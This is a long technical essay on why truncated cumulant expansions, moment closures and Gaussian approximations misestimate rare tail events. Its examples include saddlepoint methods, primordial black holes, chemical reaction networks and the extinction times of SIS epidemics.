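The range is n^(1/6) standard deviations for K = 2, n^(1/4) for K = 3 and n^(3/10) for K = 4. With a million terms, these ranges are about 10, 32 and 63 standard deviations, up to a constant factor that depends on the distribution. With ten terms, they are all below 2.

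The Edgeworth polynomials don't extend the range in this way, because they also expand the exponential as 1 + u + u²/2 + …, with u = c₀x³/√n. If u is large, a few terms of that expansion are useless, however many cumulants are used to compute u. For the waiting times at five standard deviations, u is 13.

Leaving the cumulants in the exponent doesn't help at that distance either. The estimate with skewness alone is 0.15, more than a thousand times too high, and adding the fourth cumulant brings it down to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, about five thousand times too low. For exponential waiting times, the series in the exponent converges only for x below √n, which is 3.16 here.

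Whether five standard deviations is far into the tail therefore depends on how nearly Gaussian the quantity is. Particle physicists conventionally claim a discovery at five standard deviations, which corresponds to a one-sided Gaussian tail probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. *Improved Inference for the Signal Significance* finds that third-order approximations are generally good enough at that level for three standard test statistics, even with fairly small samples.

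### When every cumulant matters

If the threshold is x = c√n for some constant c, the terms in Cramér's exponent become nc₀c³, nc₁c⁴, nc₂c⁵ and so on. They all grow in proportion to n, so increasing n no longer makes the higher cumulants less important. This is the regime of large deviations, in which the average of the n summands differs from its expected value by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. Cramér showed that the probability then falls like e^(−αn)/√n. The rate α generally differs from the Gaussian's c²/2, and when it does, the Gaussian estimate is wrong by a factor that grows exponentially with n.

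*Large Deviations in the Early Universe* (Cohen, Green and Premkumar, 2022) compares two random walks. One takes steps of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the other draws its steps from a standard Gaussian. Both kinds of step have mean 0 and variance 1, and after many steps the walks look alike. But the probability of getting at least 100 units to the right in 100 steps is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ for the Gaussian walk and 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 7.9 × 10⁻³¹, for the fixed-step walk. The Gaussian estimate is about ten million times too high here, whereas it was too low for the waiting times. The fixed-step walk has zero probability of getting further than 100 units in 100 steps, but the Gaussian estimate is still positive there.

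Cohen and colleagues also say that when such a walk gets unusually far, it is most likely because many steps were shifted slightly in the same direction, not because one step was enormous. So a walk that reaches a distant threshold looks much like an ordinary walk whose steps have a different average, which suggests a better approximation.

### Moving the centre to the threshold

Exponential tilting replaces the distribution of each term with one under which the rare event is typical. Cramér used it in his proof, following the actuary Fredrik Esscher. Let K(s) be the cumulant generating function of a single term and t the threshold for the average of the n terms.

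1. Multiply the density of each term by e^(sx) and rescale it so that it still integrates to 1. The tilted term has mean K′(s) and variance K″(s).
2. Choose s so that K′(s) = t. The tilted average is now centred on the threshold.
3. Approximate the tilted average by a Gaussian at its own centre, where the central limit theorem is most accurate.
4. Undo the tilt, which multiplies the density at t by exactly e^(n(K(s) − st)).

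The result is the saddlepoint approximation to the density of the average at t,

√(n/(2πK″(s))) · e^(n(K(s) − st)).

Daniels (1954), in *Saddlepoint Approximations in Statistics*, gave general conditions under which its relative error is of order 1/n at every possible t, however far out. This is the kind of guarantee that the Edgeworth expansion lacks. For tail probabilities, Lugannani and Rice published a companion formula in 1980:

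P(average ≥ t) ≈ 1 − Φ(w) + φ(w)(1/u − 1/w),

where u = s√(nK″(s)) and w is √(2n(st − K(s))) with the same sign as s.

For the waiting times, K(s) = −ln(1 − s). A total five standard deviations above the mean is 25.8, so t = 2.58 and s = 0.613. The tilt raises the mean wait from 1 to 2.58. Then w = 3.558, u = 5, and the formula gives 1.293 × 10⁻⁴, while the true value is 1.292 × 10⁻⁴. At the table's other tail thresholds, eight standard deviations above the mean and three below, the formula is within 0.3% of the true value.

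This example is an easy test of the method. According to *Saddlepoint approximations for the mean*, a textbook chapter, the density formula is exact up to a constant factor for only three families, and sums of exponentials belong to one of them. The chapter's other tests are harder. For the average of five uniform variables, the tail formula is never off by more than about 2.5%, even at a probability of 8 in a million, while the Edgeworth error can reach 20%. For a single variable (n = 1) from a skewed distribution, where no central limit theorem applies, the tail formula gives about half the true probability of 5 in a million.

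Results are similar in more complicated problems. *Small-sample asymptotic distributions of M-estimators of location* (Field and Hampel, 1982) reports errors of around 1% in extreme tails with only three or four observations. *Saddlepoint approximations for spatial panel data models* (2020) tested an estimator used for data from neighbouring regions. The ordinary Gaussian approximation had a relative error of about 100% in the tail, the saddlepoint error was as little as a tenth of that, and the Edgeworth estimate was sometimes negative.

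Tilting can also be combined with an Edgeworth expansion. Differential privacy limits how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data, and its guarantees depend on a small tail probability. *The Saddle-Point Accountant for Differential Privacy* (2022) tilts the relevant variable before applying an Edgeworth expansion, whereas earlier work expanded the untilted variable.

### What four cumulants can still do

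The saddlepoint formulas need K(s) at the chosen tilt, but cumulants describe K only around s = 0. If only four cumulants are known, they can still be used to approximate K. For the waiting times, this gives a tail probability of 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ at five standard deviations, which is 34% too low, while the Edgeworth expansion with the same cumulants is too low by a factor of five. At eight standard deviations, the saddlepoint estimate is too low by a factor of six and the Edgeworth estimate by a factor of 170,000.

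But three standard deviations below the mean, the same approximation gives 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, almost two million times too high. The power series for −ln(1 − s) converges only for s between −1 and 1. The upper tail requires tilts between 0 and 1, so a few cumulants are fairly accurate there. Three standard deviations below the mean, the required tilt is −18.5, where the series diverges and truncating it gives a useless approximation. Truncated cumulants can also make K″(s) negative, in which case the formula may give no answer.

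The Cornish–Fisher expansion uses the cumulants in yet another way. It starts from a probability and estimates the threshold, which is what a bank needs when it asks how large a loss it should expect to exceed on one day in a hundred. If a standard Gaussian exceeds z with the chosen probability, a standardised variable with skewness a and excess kurtosis b exceeds approximately

z + (z² − 1)a/6 + (z³ − 3z)b/24 − (2z³ − 5z)a²/36

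with that probability. For the ten waiting times, the formula puts the one-in-a-million threshold at 7.24 standard deviations above the mean. The true probability of exceeding that is 0.88 in a million, so the answer is excellent. In effect, the formula treats the variable as a smoothly stretched Gaussian, and a sum of waiting times is close to one.

In the earlier example of a Gaussian that jumps to 10 once in a billion draws, Cornish–Fisher puts the threshold for a one-in-two-billion event at 6.1, the Gaussian value, when the right answer is 10. Four cumulants help predict the tail in the waiting-time example because the same mechanism produces both ordinary and extreme totals.

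Tilting is impossible for some distributions. If a term's density falls only as a power of x, the average of e^(sX) is infinite for every positive s, so there is no K(s) to use. An extreme total is then most likely to come from a single enormous term. *Gaussianity of LISA's confusion backgrounds* (2007) considers this case for the combined signal of many faint gravitational-wave sources, and estimates that the Edgeworth expansion becomes unreliable beyond about √((m − 2) ln N) standard deviations, where N is the number of sources and m is the exponent of the power law. With m = 4, this limit is 5.3 standard deviations for a million sources and only 7.4 for a trillion.

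### Black holes from the early universe

Cosmologists face the same problem and cannot rerun the experiment. According to the theory of inflation, the universe expanded extremely fast in its first moments, stretching tiny quantum fluctuations into variations in density. These variations are almost exactly Gaussian where astronomers can measure them. But an exceptionally large one could have collapsed into a black hole. Such primordial black holes might make up some of the universe's dark matter, and their number depends on the far tail of the distribution.

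The quantity that matters is the curvature perturbation ζ, which has to be of order 1 to form a black hole and is usually much smaller. Celoria, Creminelli and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Perturbation Theory in Inflation*, write its distribution schematically as a Gaussian whose exponent is multiplied by

1 + f_NLζ + g_NLζ² + …,

where f_NL measures the skewness and g_NL the fourth cumulant. If f_NL is 1, a fluctuation of 0.05 changes the exponent by about 5%, and one of size 1 changes it by about 100%. The usual calculation therefore breaks down once ζ reaches about 1/|f_NL|. In some models with several fields, *The hand-made tail* (2021) adds, every higher moment contributes a correction of order 1 in the tail.

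Celoria and colleagues illustrate the failure with a quantum particle on a spring that stiffens slightly as it stretches. In suitable units its potential energy is x²/2 + λx⁴, with λ small. Leaving aside a slowly varying factor, its wavefunction, whose square gives the probability of finding the particle at x, is exp(−A) with

A = [(1 + 2λx²)^(3/2) − 1]/(6λ) = x²/2 + λx⁴/4 − λ²x⁶/12 + ….

Near x = 0, the first term of the series is enough. With λ = 0.01 and x = 20, the true exponent A is 433, but the first one, two and three terms sum to 200, 600 and 67. The exact expression grows like x³, and no finite number of terms reproduces that growth.

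For inflation itself, a saddlepoint method finds the most likely history leading to a given large fluctuation ζ, using the full equations instead of expanding them. For one type of interaction, with strength λ, the tail falls like exp(−λ^(−1/4)ζ^(3/2)). This decay is slower than any Gaussian's, and a series in whole powers of λ cannot produce the factor λ^(−1/4).

*The exponential tail of inflationary fluctuations* (Ezquiaga, García-Bellido and Vennin, 2019) finds that the shape of the tail can change the predicted number of black holes by several orders of magnitude. *Tail diversity from inflation* (Hooshangi, Namjoo and Noorbala, 2023) shows that single-field models can produce a tail that stops abruptly, one that falls as a power law, or even a second peak. According to Cohen and colleagues, the standard simplified theory of inflation describes typical fluctuations well, but a large enough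 fluctuation can depend on physics at energies where the theory no longer applies. When it does, no resummation of the theory's corrections can recover the tail.

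## Closing the moment equations of chemical reactions

The expansions above start from known cumulants. When the parts of a system interact over time, the cumulants are unknown too, and truncation happens earlier, in the equations used to calculate them. Chemists face this problem when they model reactions in living cells, where there may be one or two copies of a gene and only a few dozen of a protein, so chance has a large effect.

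### The master equation and its moments

Suppose a container starts empty. New molecules appear one at a time at a constant rate k, and molecules destroy each other in pairs. With n molecules present, the number of possible pairs is proportional to n(n − 1), so a suitable unit of time makes the rate of destruction exactly n(n − 1). Let P(n) be the probability of having n molecules at a given moment. It changes according to

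dP(n)/dt = kP(n − 1) + (n + 2)(n + 1)P(n + 2) − [k + n(n − 1)]P(n).

The first term is the flow of probability into n when a molecule appears, the second is the flow into n when a pair disappears from n + 2, and the last is the flow out. This is a chemical master equation, which tracks the probability of every possible molecule count. It is linear and exact, but it stands for a separate equation for each n. A system with ten kinds of molecule and up to 99 of each would need 10²⁰ equations. The usual alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, which simulates the reactions one at a time with random numbers but needs a very large number of runs to estimate the probability of a rare event.

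Moments offer a shortcut. The average of any power of n changes at a rate equal to the sum, over the reactions, of how often each occurs times how much it changes that power. A new molecule changes n² by 2n + 1, and losing a pair changes it by 4 − 4n. The first two moments therefore obey

dE[n]/dt = k + 2E[n] − 2E[n²],

dE[n²]/dt = k + (2k − 4)E[n] + 8E[n²] − 4E[n³].

As in the earlier population example, the equation for each moment involves the next moment up, so the series of equations never ends. This happens because the molecules react in pairs, at a rate that contains n². If each molecule disappeared independently of the others, every equation would involve only moments up to its own order, and a computer could solve the equations exactly.

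Setting the third cumulant to zero cuts the chain. In terms of the mean μ and the variance σ², the two equations become

dμ/dt = k + 2μ − 2μ² − 2σ²,

dσ²/dt = k + 4μ(μ − 1) − 8(μ − 1)σ².

### Four closure rules

This rule is called the normal closure because a Gaussian's third cumulant is zero. Three other closures are common. The Poisson closure sets the missing cumulants equal to the mean, as in a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events. The lognormal closure calculates the missing moments from the lower ones as if the distribution were lognormal. Central-moment neglect sets the missing moments about the mean to zero. At third order it is the same as the normal closure, but at fourth order it sets E[(n − μ)⁴] to zero, which is impossible for any quantity that varies.

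For the pair-destruction system, Bessel functions give the exact long-run distribution, so each rule can be checked against it. The table shows this check for k = 200.

| Rule | Third cumulant | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, or central-moment neglect | 0 | 10.12 | 7.80 |
| Poisson | μ | 10.14 | 7.25 |
| Lognormal | 3σ⁴/μ + σ⁶/μ³ | 10.16 | 7.00 |
| Exact | 4.4 | 10.13 | 7.56 |

All the rules get the third cumulant wrong, but their estimates of the mean are within 0.3% of the true value and their estimates of the variance are within 8%, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

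The approximation is much less accurate for a rare event, such as the container being empty. The next table compares the exact probability with that from a Gaussian with the normal closure's mean and variance. Enlarging the container without changing the chemistry multiplies k by the square of the factor by which the volume grows, so the right-hand column describes a container ten times larger.

| | k = 200 | k = 20,000 |
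|---|---|---|
| Exact mean | 10.127 | 100.125 |
| Mean from the closure | 10.115 | 100.124 |
| Exact chance of no molecules | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵¹ |
| Gaussian chance of zero or fewer | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻³¹ |

In the larger container the closure's mean is more accurate, but its estimate of the chance that the container is empty is more than 10²⁰ times too high, compared with 21 times in the smaller one. So checking a closure against the mean and variance of simulations, which is the usual test, can't show whether its tail is right.

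### Negative variances and false oscillations

When there are few molecules, a closure can get even the mean wrong. With k = 1, the normal closure has no steady state with a positive mean, although the true mean settles at 0.89. In *Validity conditions for moment closure approximations in stochastic chemical kinetics*, Schnoerr, Sanguinetti and Grima (2014) looked for such failures in four reaction systems, using normal closures that kept two to five moments. They checked whether the mean, the variance and the fourth moment about the mean stayed positive, and whether the equations settled to the same steady state from every starting point, as the true moments must.

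In one system, a gene makes proteins in bursts of 20 on average, and the proteins then destroy each other in pairs. With two moments and k = 65, every solution diverged to infinity. At k = 75, most starting points led to a sensible answer, but those with few molecules still diverged. Every starting point worked only from about k = 85, where the true mean is about 26 proteins. With three moments and k = 20, the approximation instead settled to a steady state with a negative variance.

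They also tried the Brusselator, a standard model of a chemical clock. Single runs can oscillate forever, but separate runs drift out of step, so the average over many runs must settle down. The two-moment closure was usable only at volumes between 1.4 and 22. Below that range it diverged or gave impossible moments, and above that range it oscillated forever.

In a follow-up, *Comparison of different moment-closure approximations for stochastic chemical kinetics*, Schnoerr, Sanguinetti and Grima (2015) compared the four rules with two moments each. The rules were about equally accurate where all of them gave physically possible answers, but the normal closure gave such answers over the widest range of conditions. In a model of enzymes that add and remove a phosphate group on a protein, the normal closure worked in every setting they tested, while the Poisson and lognormal closures failed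 in many. On the Brusselator, the lognormal closure failed at every volume for all three sets of reaction rates tested.

The Poisson and lognormal closures can also give different answers depending on the order of the steps. If the total number of enzyme molecules is fixed, a chemist can remove one variable from the equations either before or after closing them. Both routes should give the same answer, and with the normal closure they do.

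The ranking comes from numerical experiments on a few systems, so it may not hold elsewhere. The review *Approximation and inference methods for stochastic biochemical kinetics* (Schnoerr, Sanguinetti and Grima, 2017) cites two other studies in which the lognormal closure was much more accurate than the normal one.

### Why keeping more moments may not help

In the gene example, keeping more moments made the answers more accurate where the equations worked, but the equations worked in fewer cases. The smallest usable mean rose from 26 proteins with two moments to 31, 61 and 75 with three, four and five. More moments did help at the upper end of the range, where the Brusselator's false oscillations started at a volume of 22 with two moments and at 89, 320 and 4,900 with three, four and five.

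The reason there is no general guarantee, according to the 2017 review, is that a closure is not an expansion in a small parameter. Nothing makes the first neglected cumulant smaller than the last one kept. The system-size expansion does have a small parameter, namely one over the square root of the volume Ω. It writes the number of molecules as

n = Ωφ + √Ω ε,

where φ is the concentration predicted by ordinary chemistry without randomness and ε is the random part. Substituting this into the master equation and sorting by powers of Ω gives a Gaussian at leading order, known as the linear noise approximation, and then a series of corrections. For pair destruction with k = 200, the leading order gives a mean of 10 and a variance of 7.5. The next correction raises the mean to 10.125, very close to the exact 10.127.

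For systems with one stable state, closures share some of this good behaviour at large volumes. *The Linear-Noise Approximation and moment-closure approximations for stochastic chemical kinetics* (Singh and Grima, 2017) reports that with L moments, the absolute error in the mean concentration is proportional to Ω to the power −L. This guarantee, like the one for the Edgeworth expansion, limits only the absolute error, so it is no use for estimating the chance of an empty container, which falls exponentially with volume.

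### Two stable states

Many systems in cells, such as a gene that is mostly on or mostly off, occasionally switch between two states. The standard model is Schlögl's, in which molecules enter and leave one at a time, two molecules can help to make a third, and three can turn back into two. With the first set of rates that Schnoerr and colleagues used in 2014, the concentration settles near either 0.16 or 1.0, and the boundary between the two states is at 0.37.

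At volumes above 30, the true distribution has two peaks, but the two-moment closure has only one steady state up to a volume of 147, so it describes both peaks with a single mean and variance. Above 147, the closed equations have two steady states, and a solution that starts near one of them stays there forever. The true moments can't behave this way, because their long-run values don't depend on the starting point. But Schnoerr and colleagues found that at large volumes each steady state had roughly the right mean and variance for one of the peaks.

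The closed equations don't give the probability in each peak. To draw the full distribution, Schnoerr and colleagues had to take the two weights from the exact solution, because they knew of no way to get them from the closure. The number of steady states is also not a reliable guide to the number of peaks. With another set of rates, the true distribution had one peak at every volume they checked, but the closure still had two stable states. In the 2015 study, closures of a different two-state system had three stable states at large volumes.

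Deterministic rate equations lack the same information. *Entropy production selects nonequilibrium states in multistable systems* (2017) points out that the weights require the master equation. *Bistability* (2015) explains that the information is lost because the deterministic model takes the limit of infinite volume before the limit of infinite time, and switches never happen in an infinite volume.

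In a finite volume switches do happen, but rarely. *Markovian Dynamics on Complex Reaction Networks* (2012) notes that the probability of a switch generally falls exponentially with system size, and *Current fluctuations in nonequilibrium discontinuous phase transitions* (2021) confirms this numerically for the time that Schlögl's model takes to reach the dividing line. Because the model has only one kind of molecule and its count changes by one at a time, the standard large-volume formulas give the switching times directly. For the rates above, with time measured in average lifetimes of a single molecule, they are approximately:

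| Volume | Time to switch down | Time to switch up | Share of time in the lower state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 × 10⁷ | 1,900 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 71,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

Doubling the volume makes a switch to the lower state about two million times rarer. At a volume of 1,000, the lower state has a probability of a few in a billion. This is the kind of rare event that matters for AI safety, a completely different mode of behaviour that lasts a long time once it starts. Yet it lowers the mean by only about two millionths of a molecule, out of 1,000, and adds only 0.002 to a variance of 3,000. A Gaussian with that mean and variance gives a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ of being below the dividing line, which is too low by a factor of more than 10²¹.

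The Gaussian estimate is far too low here, but it was far too high for the empty container, so a user can't correct for the error with a safety margin in one direction.

People who need the switching rate therefore return to the probabilities of individual states. *Quantifying Rare Events in Stochastic Reaction-Diffusion Dynamics Using Tensor Networks* (2023) caps the number of molecules to make the number of states finite, then calculates the rate for Schlögl's model from the master equation.

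### Better approximating distributions

Some of these failures come from a poor choice of distribution, not from closure itself. In *A variational approach to moment-closure approximations*, Bronstein and Koeppl (2017) derive closure as a repeated fit. They start with a distribution from a chosen family, let the master equation act for an instant, replace the result with the member of the family that best matches the chosen moments, and repeat. This suggests that the family should at least describe whole, non-negative numbers of molecules, which a Gaussian does not.

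The proposed remedy is to build closures from mixtures of Poisson distributions. The test case was a species that appears at a constant rate, copies itself, and loses one molecule when two meet. At a system size of 10, all the closures tested were accurate. At 1, the normal closure diverged, and by 0.1 the lognormal closure and one based on the gamma distribution had also diverged. The closures built from Poisson mixtures did not diverge even at 0.01, though most had become inaccurate.

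Although the corrected closures avoid nonsensical results, their steady states had larger errors than those of the originals. The true count in this system varies less than a Poisson count does, and a mixture of Poissons can't reproduce that. The correction also doesn't remove false oscillations or false multiple steady states. Bronstein and Koeppl attribute these to the closure being "greedy": it makes the best fit at each instant, regardless of the effect on later fits. For example, the refitting can lose the slow drift of separate runs out of step with one another.

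The finite state projection method also counts as a closure in this framework. Its family has one free parameter for the probability of each state on a finite list, and lengthening the list can make the error as small as desired. Closure can therefore work well with a flexible enough family. For a rare event, though, the list must include the rare states and the routes to them, and it becomes enormous when there are many kinds of molecule.

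### Closures with a known error

Another response is to keep a simple closure and calculate how wrong it can be. Naghnaeian and Del Vecchio (2017), in *Robust Moment Closure Method for the Chemical Master Equation*, assume a maximum number of molecules and replace the missing moment with a constant plus a weighted sum of the known ones. They choose the weights that minimise the largest possible error over all distributions by solving a linear program (an optimisation problem that computers can handle efficiently). They also prove that a more complicated formula cannot have a smaller worst-case error.

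That error is absolute and can be large. If there is one kind of molecule, with at most 100 copies, the best such formula for the third moment in terms of the first two can be off by about 31,000. An event with a probability of one in a billion can change the third moment by at most 0.001. The guarantee is useful for means and variances, but it would still hold if the rare event never happened.

### Certified bounds

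It is also possible to avoid guessing the missing moment altogether. In the long run the moments stop changing, so for pair destruction the two exact equations become

E[n²] = E[n] + k/2,

E[n³] = (k/2 + 1)E[n] + 5k/4.

These equations leave the mean undetermined, but the moments must also belong to some distribution of non-negative numbers. This requires, among other things, that E[n²] be at least E[n]² and that E[n]E[n³] be at least E[n²]². With k = 200, the first inequality implies that the mean is at most 10.51, and the second that it is at least 9.75. The exact value, 10.13, lies between these bounds. Calculating them requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

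With more moments, the inequalities become conditions on matrices, and finding the bounds becomes a semidefinite program, another type of optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently. Kuntz, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Rigorous bounds on the stationary distributions of the chemical master equation*, apply this to Schlögl's model, among others. With three moments the bounds are loose. For one set of rates, they place the mean, which is 0.83, between 0 and 2.56. Adding moments tightens the bounds. *A Convex Approach to Steady State Moment Analysis for Stochastic Chemical Reactions* (2017) reports tight bounds on the mean and variance for proteins that join in pairs, and *Dynamic Bounds on Stochastic Chemical Kinetic Systems Using Semidefinite Programming* (2018) extends the method to moments that change over time.

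Tight bounds on a mean can still give a very loose bound on the probability of a rare event. In the pair-destruction example, the certified range for the mean also limits the variance, and Cantelli's inequality then bounds the chance of an empty container at 13%. This bound is valid but about 20,000 times the actual probability. Using more moments would lower it but require more computation. *Acceleration of Moment Bound Optimization for Stochastic Chemical Reactions* (2026) still describes the computation as quickly becoming prohibitive as the order of the moments rises, and proposes a way to reduce it.

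*Bounding Mean First Passage Times in Population Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2019) uses moment constraints to bound the average time until a system first reaches a given region. Earlier work combined moment closures with Chebyshev's inequality, which is less reliable because the closed moments may themselves be wrong.

To bound probabilities, Kuntz and colleagues first use the moment bounds to choose which states to keep, then bound the probabilities of those states with linear programs built from the master equation. When the long-run distribution is unique, these bounds converge to it as more states are kept. Because each state gets its own bounds, the method can in principle estimate a rare state's probability accurately. But the overall error it certifies is again absolute, so that error gives little information about any state whose probability is smaller.

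## Extinction in epidemic models with closed equations

In the chemical examples, an empty container soon fills up again. But a disease that dies out in an isolated population doesn't come back, so a single rare event changes the long-run outcome. Closed moment equations can predict that such a disease will persist forever, even when it is certain to die out in the exact model.

The standard example is the SIS model (for susceptible, infected, susceptible), which describes infections that leave no immunity. It has N people, n of them infected, and the unit of time is the average length of an infection. The basic reproduction number R₀ is the average number of people that one case would infect if everyone else were susceptible. The number infected then changes one person at a time:

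- n rises by one at rate λ = R₀n(1 − n/N), through infection
- n falls by one at rate μ = n, through recovery

Without randomness, a disease with R₀ above 1 settles at the endemic level, n = N(1 − 1/R₀), where the infection and recovery rates are equal. In a population of 100, this is 50 infected people for R₀ = 2 and 80 for R₀ = 5.

In the stochastic model, the mean obeys dE[n]/dt = (R₀ − 1)E[n] − (R₀/N)E[n²], so the moment equations again form an infinite chain. Truncating the chain with the normal closure gives a stable steady state. For N = 100 and R₀ = 2, this state has mean 48.96 and variance 51.1, and a solution that reaches it stays there forever.

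The true process eventually has a long enough run of recoveries to reach n = 0, where nobody is left to infect anyone. *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, by Doering, Sargsyan and Sander, gives an exact formula for the average time this takes. For N = 100 and R₀ = 2, it is about 130 million infectious periods, or 2.5 million years if an infection lasts a week. For R₀ = 5, it is about 10³⁴ infectious periods.

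### What the closed equations describe

The closure's steady state describes the disease well while it survives. If we take many copies of the population and keep only those in which someone is still infected, the distribution of n among them eventually stops changing. This limit is called the quasi-stationary distribution, and it holds its shape even though the number of surviving copies keeps falling.

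Nåsell (2019), in *Approximations of Cumulants of the Stochastic Power Law Logistic Model*, computes the quasi-stationary distribution by restarting the disease whenever it dies out, with the new number of cases drawn from a trial distribution. The long-run distribution of the restarted process becomes the next trial distribution, and the procedure repeats until the two agree. For N = 100 and R₀ = 2, the quasi-stationary mean is 48.9 and the variance is 52.3, close to the values from the closure.

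An earlier paper, *An Alternative to Moment Closure* (Nåsell, 2017), explains the agreement. The equation for the mean among surviving epidemics is the same as the one above, except for an extra term q₁E[n], where q₁ is the probability that exactly one person is infected. Only q₁ appears because the disease can die out only from n = 1. In the example, q₁ is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, so dropping the extra term changes the mean by less than a millionth of a person per infectious period, but it also removes extinction from the equations.

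Several early papers, including one by Nåsell from 2003, mistook the positive steady state for the long-run distribution of the whole process, in which the number infected is zero. *Extinction times and moment closure in the stochastic logistic process* finds that the closure's first three moments are exactly those of an adjusted process in which extinction cannot occur.

Nåsell's alternative writes each cumulant as a series in powers of N and matches the terms, instead of closing the equations. This also shows how large the errors are. For R₀ = 2, his formula for the quasi-stationary mean is off by about 0.01 of a person at N = 100 and 0.0005 at N = 400. This improves on a closure with unknown error, but it still covers only the first few cumulants.

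Let q₁ be the quasi-stationary probability that exactly one person is infected. That person recovers at rate 1, so the disease dies out at rate q₁ and lasts 1/q₁ infectious periods on average. Estimating the extinction time therefore means estimating q₁, a tail probability of the quasi-stationary distribution.

This calculation assumes that the disease has established itself. *Extinction time of the logistic process* (2018) proves that, in a large population, n₀ initial cases die out early with probability R₀ to the power −n₀. With R₀ = 2 and one initial case, this happens half the time. The true mean then levels off at about half the endemic level for a very long time, because half the outbreaks have ended. The closure's endemic steady state, however, is the same for any number of initial cases.

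Extinction is also much more likely for some diseases that leave immunity. Nåsell gives large-population formulas for a model with births, deaths and lifelong immunity. For a two-week infection with R₀ = 15 in a city of a million people who live 70 years, the formulas give an average of about 510 cases with a standard deviation of 250. Zero is only two standard deviations below the mean, and a Gaussian with these values puts 2% of its probability on negative numbers of cases, so the closure's assumption is doubtful here even for ordinary fluctuations.

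### Deriving the extinction time

In the SIS model, the quasi-stationary distribution follows almost directly from the rates of infection and recovery. Let π(n) be the probability of n infected people. Because extinction is so slow, upward moves from n to n + 1 nearly balance downward moves from n + 1 to n:

λ(n)π(n) ≈ μ(n + 1)π(n + 1).

So, apart from factors that vary slowly, each step towards extinction divides the probability by the ratio of infections to recoveries,

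ρ = λ/μ = R₀(1 − n/N).

This ratio is 1 at the endemic level and rises to about R₀ when almost nobody is infected. The total cost of getting from the endemic level to extinction is the product of all these ratios. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and for large N the sum is close to an integral over x = n/N:

N ∫ ln[R₀(1 − x)] dx = N(ln R₀ − 1 + 1/R₀), with x running from 0 to 1 − 1/R₀.

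The average extinction time grows like e to this power. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) also gives the factor in front, √(2π/N) · R₀/(R₀ − 1)². For N = 100 and R₀ = 2, the complete formula gives 123 million infectious periods, 4% below the exact value of 128 million. The exponent mostly determines the size, so the comparisons below ignore the factor in front unless noted.

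### Two truncations with opposite errors

A common shortcut treats n as a continuous quantity. The probability of n infected people, P(n), gains from infections at n − 1 and recoveries at n + 1. Expanding those neighbouring terms in a Taylor series around n gives the Kramers–Moyal expansion:

∂P/∂t = −∂[(λ − μ)P]/∂n + (1/2) ∂²[(λ + μ)P]/∂n² − (1/6) ∂³[(λ − μ)P]/∂n³ + ….

The kth term contains the kth moment of the jumps, which is each jump's rate times its size to the power k, summed over the kinds of jump. Every jump here is +1 or −1, so every odd moment is λ − μ and every even moment is λ + μ. Keeping only the first two terms gives the diffusion approximation, or Fokker–Planck equation, which replaces the individual infections and recoveries with a steady drift plus Gaussian noise.

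When there is no net flow of probability, the diffusion approximation requires (λ − μ)P = (1/2) d[(λ + μ)P]/dn. Each step towards extinction then lowers ln P by about 2(ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1), instead of the true ln ρ. Adding up the steps gives the exponent

(2N/R₀)[(R₀ − 1) − 2 ln((R₀ + 1)/2)].

Another shortcut is to fit a Gaussian to the quasi-stationary distribution. To leading order, its mean is N(1 − 1/R₀) and its variance is N/R₀. Under this fit, each step towards extinction lowers ln P by ρ − 1, and the exponent is N(R₀ − 1)²/(2R₀). The table compares the exponents for N = 100.

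| | R₀ = 2 | Extinction estimated as | R₀ = 5 | Extinction estimated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True exponent | 19.3 | | 80.9 | |
| Diffusion approximation | 18.9 | 1.5 times too frequent | 72.1 | 6,900 times too frequent |
| Gaussian | 25.0 | 290 times too rare | 160 | 2 × 10³⁴ times too rare |

The errors have opposite signs because the two methods drop third-order information about different quantities. The diffusion approximation drops the third moment of the jumps, λ − μ. Below the endemic level, infections outnumber recoveries, so this moment is positive and the random changes in n are skewed upwards. Long runs of recoveries are therefore rarer than under Gaussian noise with the same variance, so the diffusion approximation overestimates the extinction rate.

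The fitted Gaussian sets the third cumulant of n itself to zero, but the actual value is negative. Nåsell's numerical value for N = 100 and R₀ = 2 is −58. This reflects a longer tail on the side of extinction, which a Gaussian misses.

*Stationarity in moment closure and quasi-stationarity of the SIS model* (Martins, Pinto and Stollenwerk, 2012) gives the exact long-run distribution for a version of the model in which the last infected person cannot recover. Apart from a factor of 1/n, where n is the number of infected people, the number of healthy people follows a Poisson distribution with mean N/R₀. For N = 100 and R₀ = 5, the mean is 20. A Gaussian with mean and variance 20 looks similar near 20. But extinction requires 100 healthy people, where the probability, ignoring prefactors, is about e⁻⁸¹ under the Poisson distribution and e⁻¹⁶⁰ under the Gaussian.

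The direction of the Gaussian's error depends on the model. *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations* (Assaf and Meerson, 2016) analyses an animal population with birth rate R₀n and death rate n + R₀n²/N. Its equation without randomness is the same as the SIS model's, so with N = 100 and R₀ = 5 it also settles at 80. But its variance is 100, compared with 20 for the SIS model, its third cumulant is positive, and its true extinction exponent is 48, compared with 81. The Gaussian exponent is 32, which makes extinction 7 million times too frequent. The diffusion exponent is 44, which makes it about 30 times too frequent. The diffusion approximation always makes extinction too frequent in models like these, where n changes by one at a time, because 2(ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1) is less than ln ρ whenever ρ is above 1.

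The diffusion approximation works well for extinction only when R₀ is close to 1. Near that threshold, the exponent in its estimate of the extinction time is too small by about N(R₀ − 1)⁴/48, so R₀ − 1 must be small compared with N^(−1/4). Doering and colleagues give a stricter condition, with N^(−1/3) instead. Under either condition, a larger population makes the approximation less reliable for extinction, although it makes it more accurate for ordinary fluctuations. For N = 1,000, Doering and colleagues' formulas, including the factors in front of the exponentials, show that the diffusion estimate of the extinction time is 56 times too short at R₀ = 2 and 7 billion times too short at R₀ = 3.

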